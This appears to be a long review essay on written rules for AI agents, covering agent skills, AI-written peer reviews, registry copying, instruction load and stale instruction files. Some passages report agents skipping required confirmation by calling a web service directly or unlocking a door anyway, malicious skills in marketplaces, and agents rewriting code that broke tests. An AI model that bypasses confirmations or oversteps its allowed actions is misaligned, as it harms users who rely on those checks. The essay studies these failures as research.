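The notes on reporting guidelines give the date K-Dense last checked them, 23 July 2026, and users are supposed to recheck the originals for any later review. The notes can still become outdated, but the date gives readers a reason to check them against the originals.

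None of this shows that the skill produces better reviews. Kassis and colleagues say they have not tested whether their library improves an agent's scientific work. K-Dense has benchmarked several skills but does not regard those tests as validation of the whole collection. The automated checks test things such as whether the files have the right format and the scripts run, but they cannot establish that a procedure is the right one. Kassis and colleagues consider skills about method and judgement the hardest to evaluate.

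They call for testing the agent with and without the skills and marking the results against published conventions. Marking them against the skill's own text would only show that the agent had followed it. A test of a review skill could use papers with known errors, including errors that the skill doesn't mention.

### When a marker of good science becomes a filter

A journal could also use such rules to decide which papers deserve a human reviewer's time. Hullman (2026), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objects to many versions of this idea in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link features a machine can detect to research quality.

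Hullman separates two uses of such features. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and its code reproduces the reported numbers. A paper that fails these checks has a clear problem, though passing them doesn't make it good. Epistemic filtering judges a paper's scientific value from signs such as whether the authors registered their analysis in advance. Hullman thinks current AI systems are well suited to integrity checks, but that developers often end up doing epistemic filtering as if researchers had already settled what the signs mean.

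One contested sign is replication, in which researchers repeat a study on new data. A real effect can fail to replicate if the new study is too small to detect it. A false effect can also replicate every time, as when a model keeps outscoring other models on a test because the answers leaked into its training data.

In preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This helps readers see which analyses were planned, but a journal that requires it may penalise exploratory work, which looks for new questions. Another proposal is to run every reasonable version of an analysis and trust a result that appears in most of them. But the level of agreement depends on which versions someone chooses to run, so 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% chance that the result is true.

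Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much two signs would help a reviewer: a successful replication and a statistically significant result. Both helped identify effects that were large compared with the noise, but neither helped determine whether the reported direction of an effect was correct. Because a check can help with one question and not another, describing a rule as a measure of "quality" obscures which questions it can help answer.

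The obvious reply is that journals have to filter somehow. Submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers, and tired human reviewers also rely on crude signs, usually without admitting it. Hullman accepts that the number of submissions may rule out a ban on AI review. The disagreement is then whether a written rule is better than many private habits. Authors can see a written rule and challenge it. But a bad rule in a shared library could affect every paper in a field, while one reviewer's bad habit affects only the papers that reviewer reads.

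Hullman would require anyone who proposes a check to explain what it is supposed to reveal, what decision it should influence, when it would mislead, and how authors might respond to it. This seems a reasonable requirement for a rule that will influence thousands of decisions. Hullman thinks leaving the final decision to a person is not enough, because if the developers can't explain what a warning means, a busy reviewer is unlikely to work it out.

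### How authors respond to known criteria

Authors will adapt to any criterion that affects their chances of acceptance, as some advertising companies adapt to EasyList's rules. Economists have studied the same problem in employment. If an employer can measure only part of a job, employees have a reason to put more effort into that part and less into the rest. A conference that rewards preregistration and replication may get more of both but less work on theory or on whether a test measures what it should.

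Rules for reviewers are partly meant to change how authors do their research. If authors know that a reviewer will object to counting cells from the same mouse as independent samples, they may use more mice. But authors can satisfy some other criteria without improving the study. For example, they can meet a demand for a limitations section by admitting only to harmless limitations.

Some researchers want a moratorium on AI-written reviews until developers can show that authors can't get better reviews just by rewriting a paper. Hullman doubts that developers can show this, because no fixed set of visible signs captures scientific quality. Hullman would prefer that developers state what each check misses and how authors could exploit it.

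### Better reviews from general instructions

Stronger models may need less guidance than the ones Li and colleagues tested. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on a paper before its author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

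Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the manuscript and rapidPeer's guidelines for human reviewers, and once with a prompt written for an AI and access to web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It ranked the AI review higher in 87–100% of pairs, a range King and Worthington give for all the comparisons together, covering overall quality and every individual area, such as methods or use of sources. Incorrect claims were about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

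An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written each one. They preferred the AI review in most cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The AI judge, GPT-5.5, made its overall ranking without seeing the manuscript, which could favour a review that only looked thorough. When the researchers gave it the manuscript and repeated the comparison, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

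This is strong evidence that a leading model can write comments that informed readers prefer to those of well-paid experts. But the editors judged only ten pairs, and King and Worthington did not measure whether following the advice improved authors' papers.

The AI reviewer seems to have had very little field-specific instruction. The rapidPeer guidelines were the same for statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative work: read the whole paper, be comprehensive and help the author revise it. The AI's prompt was apparently also the same for every field. The model therefore did well without anything like ARRIVE or a list of a discipline's common mistakes.

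Field rules might have improved the reviews further, since King and Worthington didn't test a version that included them. But there may be less room for improvement than with kernel code, because a large model's training data probably includes most of the conventions for research papers. If so, Gushchin's advice to leave out what the model already learned in training would apply here too, and a review skill would focus on what specialists rarely publish, such as which instrument drifts or which popular dataset has a flaw.

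### Commenting and choosing

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI reviews can help improve papers, but thinks deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers. Some evidence suggests that models are worse at such decisions than at commenting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

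The best model's score of 60 percent is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would get 46 right on average, and 55 or more about one time in 25, so even the best model was not clearly better than guessing. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reports a November rerun with newer models in which two scored near chance and one scored below it.

King and Worthington's result is compatible with TASTE because the tasks are different. A reviewer can list a paper's real weaknesses without knowing which ones justify rejecting it. A proposal also has no results to check, so choosing one depends more on a sense of what is likely to work. The experts in TASTE didn't fully agree, and their preferences might be wrong.

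The same split appears in Fichtl and colleagues' study. Llama's reviews covered more of the weaknesses that people had raised than a typical human review did, mainly because they were much longer. Yet Llama's average score was 8.00 for accepted ICLR papers and 8.03 for rejected ones.

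## Public registries of agent skills

Turner and K-Dense each publish a review skill that anyone can copy. Public registries are searchable catalogues of agent skills for tasks ranging from formatting spreadsheets to reviewing code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million entries in registries and public code repositories in spring 2026, compared with 37,000 in a count from January. Some skills appear in more than one source, so the number of distinct skills is smaller.

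Only a small part of the material in public registries of agent skills is for AI reviewers. But the registries give researchers their first chance to see what happens to thousands of shared prompt files after people copy them.

### What happens to a copied skill

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a large public registry, with 23,199 skills from 5,876 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each registry skill had at least 20 installations, and the GitHub sample excluded projects that were mostly collections of skills.

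To find out which project skills were copies, they looked for a registry skill with the same name and then measured how much of the text matched:

```
similarity = 2 × (length of longest common subsequence)
             / (length of file A + length of file B)
```

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that both files contain in the same order, ignoring gaps. If a project deletes 200 characters from a 1,000-character skill and changes nothing else, the two files share 800 characters, and the similarity is 1,600 / 1,800, or 0.89. Gao and colleagues treated any pair with the same name and a similarity of at least 0.1 as a copy. They checked this low threshold by reading 30 pairs that scored between 0.1 and 0.3, and 28 were real copies. The method misses renamed copies.

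Excluding skills unrelated to software engineering, the projects had 2,462 copies of registry skills. Three quarters were almost identical to the registry version when the projects adopted them. By May 2026, the projects had left 1,295 of the copies (53%) unchanged since adopting them.

An unchanged copy isn't necessarily out of date. Skills date only from October 2025, so even the oldest copies had been in use for only about seven months. Even in XCON, whose paid staff changed about half of its rules in a year, a few months without a change would not have been alarming. It's more worrying that projects missed corrections. The registry version had changed since adoption for about 1,210 copies, and only about a fifth of them matched the first update. Projects had left about 520 of these copies untouched and edited the other 689. Of the edited copies, 429 had diverged from the registry version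 instead of taking in the update. SpamAssassin's users had a tool that fetched corrected rules for them.

Gao and colleagues also read the changes to 444 skills. When projects adapted a skill they had taken from a registry, they removed material almost as often as they added it. In skills that projects had apparently written themselves, additions outnumbered removals by about six to one. People mostly added checks, prohibitions and advice. The comparison used only the first and last versions of each file, so it couldn't detect rules that were added and later withdrawn. Even so, the files were clearly growing, and models follow long files less reliably.

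Licences and authors' names were the only material that people often deleted, usually when they adopted a skill from the registry. This tidying is understandable, but it leaves later readers with no obvious person to ask about a doubtful rule. TEIRESIAS stored the author's name with each new rule for MYCIN.

About 24% of the sampled skills that projects had written and changed included an update for a renamed file or a replaced tool. For example, one project corrected a skill after renaming a configuration file that the skill mentioned. This gives some support to the kernel developers who want to keep review guides in the kernel's own source, where people changing the code are more likely to see them. However, the figure doesn't measure how many renames went unnoticed.

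Gao and colleagues argue that stale guidance does more damage in a skill than in ordinary documentation, because a person can notice an outdated instruction and work around it, whereas an agent carries it out. They did not test this, and they probably underrate agents, which can sometimes tell that an instruction is wrong. But noticing doesn't always help. *No Attack Required*, by Li and colleagues, describes a skill with instructions to publish documents using a command that included a confirmation option. The command did not exist. When the agent saw it fail, it sent a request straight to the web service and published the document without any confirmation.

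An AI reviewer with an outdated rule about lock order may not get even that much warning, because no command fails and the false comment looks like any other. The reviewer will discover the mistake only if it compares the rule with the current code, and it has little reason to do so when the rule is stated confidently.

### Skill smells

Programmers call a feature of a program, such as a very long function, a "code smell" if it often accompanies a deeper problem. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, applied the idea to SKILL.md files. They extracted 26 recommendations from 29 online guides to writing agent skills and defined a smell for the failure to follow each one. The guides recommend a step for checking the output, so a file without one has the smell "No Validation Step". When guides disagreed about a recommendation, the researchers followed the majority.

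They then examined 238 popular skills, each from a different project. Simple scripts detected five of the smells, and a language model checked for the other 21. On 53 files that the researchers had also labelled by hand, the model was right about 79% of the smells it reported and found 78% of those present. Of the 238 skills, 237 had at least one smell, and the average was 10.5.

The result of over 99% nearly follows from the definition, because a file has to pass all 26 checks to count as clean, and 20 of the smells are omissions. The most common, in 94% of files, was the lack of any text to discourage the agent from talking itself out of a required step. Others include having no decision tree, no way to track progress and no point at which the agent asks a person for help. A skill that lists three facts about a kernel lock may not need any of these.

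Smells also rarely went away. Hong and colleagues followed 142 of the files through every recorded change up to June 2026, and no smell became less common. In the final weeks, after all 142 files existed, the rates hardly changed. We would expect this if authors either didn't know about the recommendations or didn't think their skills needed them, because an omission remains until someone adds what is missing.

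Nobody has yet shown that a smell makes an agent's work worse. Hong and colleagues call whether it does "an open question" and argue from research on prompts in general that harm is likely. A better test would be to repair one smell at a time and run the same tasks before and after each repair.

Time-sensitive information is the smell closest to the failure of SpamAssassin's date rule, and the detector found it in only about 3% of files. The other 97% may still become outdated as the code changes. The detector reads only the skill, so it can't detect those changes.

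### Whether skills improve the work

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in areas such as laboratory analysis, finance and network security, and a program checks whether each result is correct. An agent attempts every task both without skills and with curated ones, which contributors took from public collections or wrote from their own experience. A curated skill can teach a method but must not contain the task's answer.

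Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools and skills. With three attempts at each task, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

For three of the combinations, they also had the model write its own skills before attempting the task:

| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with the model's own skills |
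|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some of the models' skills were confidently wrong. But agents also failed to open skills they had just written, and the writing took effort away from the task, so the losses don't reflect only the quality of the text. An earlier version of the benchmark also found an average loss, but a much smaller one of 1.3 points, according to *SkillsBench Review*.

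This is a warning for the kernel's review guides, most of which a model wrote. The benchmark did not test having a person correct the model's draft, which is what Mason hopes for and what K-Dense usually does. A guide that no maintainer has corrected is closer to the skills the models wrote than to the curated ones.

The gain from curated skills is probably somewhat inflated. The benchmark's maintainers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average covers tasks where a skill was likely to matter. The curated skills also gave the agent more text to read, and no test compared them with irrelevant text of the same length. Still, an improvement in all 18 combinations is hard to explain away. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that curated skills raised the pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6% in the benchmark's earlier version. The gain was about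 the same in the later version, although agents without skills passed many more tasks than before.

Skills helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific procedures from their training. If so, a field with unusual methods has more to gain from writing down its rules than a field whose conventions are already well documented online.

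On 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse with curated skills, by up to 7.4 points. In several cases the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked, or replaced a better approach the model would have chosen by itself. Tasks with compact or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the most exhaustive documentation gained only 0.7. These were different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but the result is still a reason not to fix skill smells by adding every missing section.

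Agents often skip steps in a skill even after opening it. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks and scored only the requirements that a strong model would not have met without the skill. When agents had opened the right skill, no model averaged more than 64% of the required steps. Agents that followed less than about half of a skill tended to complete less of the task than the same model did with no skills. Han and colleagues think a partly followed procedure is worse than none because the agent commits to an unfamiliar method and doesn't finish it. That may be right, but a run that goes wrong for some other reason would also leave both the procedure and the task unfinished.

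The newest models in both benchmarks are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but their November paper describes the design and has no results yet. Each model will work without skills, with a skill a person has selected, and with a library it has to choose from. They will also run every condition with and without memory of earlier successes, since an agent that remembers how it solved a task may no longer need the skill.

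Their test has only four tasks so far, but some of them resemble reviewing a paper more than most SkillsBench tasks do. In one, the agent measures a ball of cells from microscope images, and it fails if it reports a volume from an image that can't support one. A good reviewer also has to judge whether an author's data can support the reported measurements.

None of these benchmarks gives a separate result for code review. Awesome Reviewers, a public collection of prompts from the company Baz, is made for code review. Its prompts come from past review comments in open-source projects, much as FLINT's rules came from the kernel's mailing lists. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the prompts improve reviews, though FLINT's results make it plausible that they could. As with the kernel's guides, testing this would require comparing reviews with and without the prompts, on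 sound patches as well as patches with known bugs.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

An agent chooses skills by their descriptions, so adding a skill to a library can make the agent miss another, which could not happen in an inference engine.

Han and colleagues installed the skill that a task required, either alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others chosen at random. The agents used the right skill less often when the library held ten skills than when it held one, but adding more made little difference. They seldom picked a wrong skill. In most failures, the agent didn't open any skill.

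The harness also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% in both. A community that tests its skills with one agent may therefore know little about how often they will load in another. When Han and colleagues put the whole skill into the agent's instructions from the start, the weaker models used it much more often. A community with a few rules that apply to every review may do better putting them in a file that always loads.

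Libraries with more than 30 skills cause further trouble. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which the only thing that varied was the number of skills:

| Skills in the library | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 16–32 | About 96–98% |
| 64 | 92% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 64% |

K-Dense's library of 163 skills would fall in the steep part of this decline. According to the survey, the drop can come earlier or later, depending on how long the descriptions are and how much the skills overlap. It helps to group the skills so that the agent chooses a category first.

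Public registries are far larger, and an agent needs a search program to narrow them down. *SkillZip* (2026) describes a test that kept the requests the same while the library grew from 200 skills to 100,000. One existing search program's first choice was correct 72.1% of the time with the small library and 41.8% with the large one. SkillZip's own method, which ranks sections of skills instead of whole skills, fell less, from about 78% to 65%. In *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a repository of more than 600,000 skills and also found that leading models were still weak at retrieving skills and at combining several of them.

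In the large library, the existing program usually erred by choosing a skill that matched the task's topic but was wrong for the task. The rate of this mistake rose from 8.5% to 48.2%. Han and colleagues saw a different result, probably because random skills seldom resemble each other, while a huge library contains many near-duplicates.

If a reviewer opens no skill, it writes its review without the community's rules, and the patch's author has no way to tell. If it instead opens a guide to the right lock but for a different version of the kernel, it may report a correct patch as a bug and cite a rule as evidence.

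### Security weaknesses and broken safety rules

Someone who installs a skill lets a stranger instruct an agent that can often read private files and run programs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. They counted both deliberate attacks and careless habits, such as asking for more access than the skill needs. They judged that 5.2% of the skills had features strongly suggesting malice.

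The odds of a weakness were about twice as high for skills that included scripts as for those with only written instructions. This favours writing review rules in plain text where that is enough, though written instructions can also misdirect an agent.

Scanners can overstate how many skills are malicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and noted that up to 46.8% of skills had been classed as malicious in reports from individual marketplaces. They then checked whether each flagged skill made sense as part of the project it came from. A tool for testing a company's defences, for example, has good reason to contain code that looks like an attack. After this check, only 0.52% of the skills still looked suspicious.

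This doesn't contradict the figure of 26.1%, because a skill can fit its project and still handle a user's files unsafely. The larger figure is therefore not the share of skills designed to do harm. Still, 0.52% of the collection is more than 1,200 skills, and a reviewer may be handling an unpublished manuscript or security fix.

Skills that are not malicious can also break their own safety rules, as 120 of 402 did in Li and colleagues' tests with ordinary requests. One smart-home skill required the agent always to confirm before unlocking a door. The confirmation step needed a person to type an answer, so it failed when an agent ran the program, and the door unlocked anyway.

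When a separate language model read the safety rules of the document skill that published without confirmation, it rated them well written and clear. The faults appeared only when Li and colleagues ran the skill and recorded what the agent did.

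## Which of the old failures recur, and what has changed

Brittleness, maintenance decay and trouble with elicitation turn up in almost every case, though not equally.

| Case | Brittleness | Maintenance decay | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Performance could collapse just outside its field | Little evidence, since it never went into regular use | Physicians often couldn't explain their own rules |
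| XCON | Early on, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders | Rules became harder to change, but results stayed satisfactory | Experts remembered exceptions when they saw mistakes |
| Thyroid reports | Each gap lasted until an expert noticed a wrong report | Upkeep was light once experts could add exceptions | Experts' reasons held only in context |
| Hospital alerts | Some fired for the wrong patients | One stopped for over two years unnoticed | 37 of 68 faulty rules were wrong from the first day |
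| SpamAssassin and EasyList | A date rule penalised ordinary mail in 2010 | 90% of the EasyList rules in one test matched nothing | Easy, because most people recognise spam and advertisements |
| Kernel review guides | Results differ from run to run | One claim became wrong when the code changed | A model writes the drafts, and few experts have time to correct them |
| Paper-review guidelines | Rewording a guideline changed the error | Too recent to judge | Checklists from past reviews did worse than the best official text |
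| Public skills | Curated skills made 13 of 87 tasks worse | Most copies missed later updates | Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered pass rates |

Expert systems failed consistently, so a person who found a gap could write a rule and check that it worked. A language model may handle a case without an extra rule and still miss the same case another time.

### How the reading of a rule varies

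*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test in which a model got credit for a task only if it also succeeded on several close variants, such as rewordings. Scores fell by up to 61.8%, and GPT-5's fell least, by 18.3%. Some of the fall comes from the stricter marking, because a model that occasionally fails at random will also score lower when it has to succeed every time. The cause makes little difference to an author whose patch gets only one review.

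The effect of a rule also depends on the model. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) covers 117 combinations of a skill and a web project, each tested with four models. In 74% of them, the skill helped at least one model and harmed at least one other. One database skill raised Sonnet 4's pass rate by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 points each. But across all the combinations, the effects on different models were almost uncorrelated. Random variation between runs would produce the same pattern, so the 74% probably overstates how often a skill really helps one model and harms another.

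Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, measured how much of the difference between models was random. They ran four models on tasks without the relevant skills to find out which skills each model didn't need. The results differed between any two models for 14–23% of the skills, while resampling one model's runs changed the result for only 5–9%. Most of the difference between models was therefore not due to chance, so a community can't assume that a rule it has tested on one model will suit another.

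### Many rules at once

The best-known experiment on instruction load is IFScale, published by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in 2025. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, each a separate instruction. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while other models declined steadily or dropped off early. Most of the errors were omissions, and with 150–200 instructions the models missed more from the end of the list.

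Kutomanov also describes a 2026 successor by Eliav, who gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, almost no answer followed all of them, whatever the format or position of the list. That sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, then:

```
chance of following all n rules = 0.95^n

n = 20:  36%
n = 80:  less than 2%
```

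A reviewer with those 80 rules would still follow 76 of them on average, but the patch's author would have no way of knowing which ones it had missed.

Most of the rules in a review guide are irrelevant to a given patch, which probably makes the guide easier for a model to follow. Kutomanov tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but this limit fell to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Newer models can probably handle more rules, but 20 that apply everywhere may still be harder to follow than 40 that seldom apply.

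However, a rule that requires tracing a lock through code is harder to follow than one that requires including a word. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Compliance generally fell as the instructions got longer or contained more constraints, and Kutomanov notes that even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

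Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, cites an experiment with a contrary result. Across 1,650 sessions, neither the length of an instruction file nor conflicts within it significantly changed how well agents followed instructions. The results may differ because a long file does not necessarily contain many rules that all apply at once. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports McMillan's related finding that the structure of the file made no difference, but compliance fell as a session went on.

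The choice of judge can also distort such results. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions to follow at once. According to Kutomanov, when there were ten, a language model judged 65.7% of the answers fully compliant, while a program that checked each instruction passed only 21.3%.

### When a rule contradicts the code

In one test, coding agents usually followed out-of-date rules, even though a model that reads both a rule and the code should be able to notice when the rule is out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files required one convention while all the existing code followed another. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages where the code used `logging`. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, they followed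 the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. The same training makes agents more likely to follow a stale rule than the code. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

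A rules file can contradict the code without being out of date, because the team may have just adopted a rule that its old code doesn't follow yet. A reviewer that always deferred to existing code would then let new patches repeat the old mistake.

A wrong path or command does less damage, because it usually produces an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had two Claude models fix 22 bugs, each with the relevant line left outdated, corrected or removed. In 133 runs, the agent followed the outdated line to a folder that no longer existed, and in 130 of those it recovered, typically within a few steps. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

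But some of the errors were easy to miss. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests, although the tool reported success. Agents mentioned the outdated line in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs, and none corrected it or suggested doing so, so the next agent would have the same problem.

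Applying an outdated rule for reviewers usually produces no error, so these rules are more like Xu and Wu's conventions than like a missing folder. Stale text also seems to be common. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Treude and Baltes flagged possibly stale references to code in the files of 23.0% of 356 projects.

Language models can search for stale text, but they find contradictions more easily than other errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three Claude models audit a personal collection of documents and scripts with 47 known stale statements. A single run by Sonnet 5.5, the best of the three, found about half. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted errors, and over nine runs the models caught every schedule that contradicted another file but only 6 of 18 wrong descriptions of what a script did.

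### When the model changes

A new language model may contain more knowledge about kernel locks than the old one, whereas updating an inference engine adds no such knowledge. A rule that is still true can therefore become useless, or even harmful, when the model changes.

*SkillDuet* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps on simulated household tasks and directly measured how much a fixed set of skills, extracted from the model's attempts before training, helped it along the way. On average, the skills added 27.0 percentage points to its success rate over the first 50 steps and 9.6 over the next 50, but lowered it by 2.0 over the last 50. The model was practising the same kind of task that the skills covered, so an ordinary model upgrade would probably reduce their benefit less. *SkillForge* (2026) describes similar reversals and attributes them mainly to rigid procedures.

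Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried this with rules from everyday use, replaying five past mistakes with and without the fixes that had followed them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the mistake did not recur even without the fix. Only one of those three comparisons removed a written rule, and each condition had three runs, so this is only weak evidence that some rules become unnecessary. The fourth mistake, failing to update the number of skills stated in other documents, recurred in all three runs without its fix, an automatic check.

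Upgrading the model can also change an AI reviewer's standards. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models the same review form and papers submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, favored accepting 82% of the papers in one sample. Opus 5.5, from September, favored accepting 12%, and human reviewers favored accepting 31%. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

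Changing the prompt did not close the gap. Guo's standard prompt included a sentence against inflating or deflating scores. Without it, acceptance rose to 95% for Opus 4.6 and 21% for Opus 5.5. When Guo instead stated an acceptance rate of about 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A conference that added the sentence to restrain Opus 4.6 would also have made Opus 5.5, which was already too strict, even stricter.

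The two versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. The newer version also listed more weaknesses, a median of 27 per paper against 12. Another model checked these against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's, so most of the extra criticism apparently had a basis in the papers. A rule such as "look harder for weaknesses" might have improved the older version's reviews but only made the newer version's longer.

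Following instructions more closely can also cause problems. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, in which the company warned that old prompts might stop working because the model followed instructions more closely and inferred less. A badly worded rule that was harmless because one model didn't follow it may do harm once a newer model does.

A rule's effect does not always reverse when the model changes. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) compared skills for finding items on a screen under two models, and no skill clearly helped one and clearly harmed the other. The sizes of the effects did change, though, and the test could have missed small reversals. Wang and colleagues removed 18 skills that a model seemed able to do without, and its benchmark results did not detectably change. Removing every skill lowered its score by 19.1 points, so a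 capable model can still need some skills.

### Whether instruction files help

Many coding agents read a standing instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. Studies disagree about whether this is worth doing. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) reported savings, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found mostly extra cost, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found little effect of any kind.

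| Study | Comparison | Tasks completed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | One agent on 124 code changes, with and without the file | About the same | Lower median running time and fewer output tokens |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Four agents on 438 tasks, with no file or a machine-written one, and on 138 of the tasks also with the developers' own file | Up 2.4% with developers' files, down 0.5% and 2% with machine-written ones, none of it significant | Cost up 20–23% with machine-written files and up to 19% with developers' files |
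| Khatri | Two agents on 15 and 17 tasks, with no file, the full file, or notes to open when needed | 53–56% for Claude Code and 53–59% for Codex | Mostly unchanged |

None of the studies found a clear gain in completed tasks, so their results on that measure are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on effort, perhaps because of what the files contained. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the files closely, which meant running more tests and reading more code. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, by contrast, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though on only five tasks.

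Khatri offers another explanation, which is that a file can change the outcome only on a task that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted had such mixed results for only one agent, so studies of different agents could disagree even on the same tasks. Khatri also attributed the failures that came close to passing to poor design or implementation, rather than to a missing fact that the file could have supplied. But the experiment was so small that it would miss a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time.

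None of this contradicts Srikanth's finding that written rules greatly improved a reviewer's results. The AGENTS.md studies measured whether finished code passed its tests, and few tests check the kind of convention Srikanth measured, such as which names outside products rely on. The studies are better evidence against padding a file with a description of the project, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that such overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

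Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules helped coding agents about as much as rules that people had selected. Only explicit prohibitions helped on their own. If the same were true of reviewers, some of a rule library's benefit would come from making the model more careful, whatever the rules contained. A test of a library should therefore include a set of unrelated rules for comparison.

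### Machine drafts and expert corrections

MYCIN's physicians usually needed a programmer to turn their knowledge into rules. A model can now draft rules from code, past reviews or a mailing list, so producing the text is no longer the bottleneck, but the quality of the drafts is less certain. Developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones on the 138 tasks where Gloaguen and colleagues could compare the two.

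*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the opposite for rules refined by a program. On one benchmark, GPT-5 mini passed 46% of tasks with the refined rules and 31% with human-written ones. *SkillCommit* (2026) describes a system that replays stored cases before it accepts a change to a machine-drafted skill, much as ripple-down rules used cornerstone cases. In a sample of seven groups of skills, it adopted 17 new versions and held back another 17. The finished skills raised a small model's accuracy by 21 to 26 points on average.

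Testing seems to matter more than how good a draft sounds. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), researchers gave a model a list of qualities to aim for when it wrote skills. A list of qualities that only sounded plausible usually made the skills less useful, while a list the researchers had validated improved all of them.

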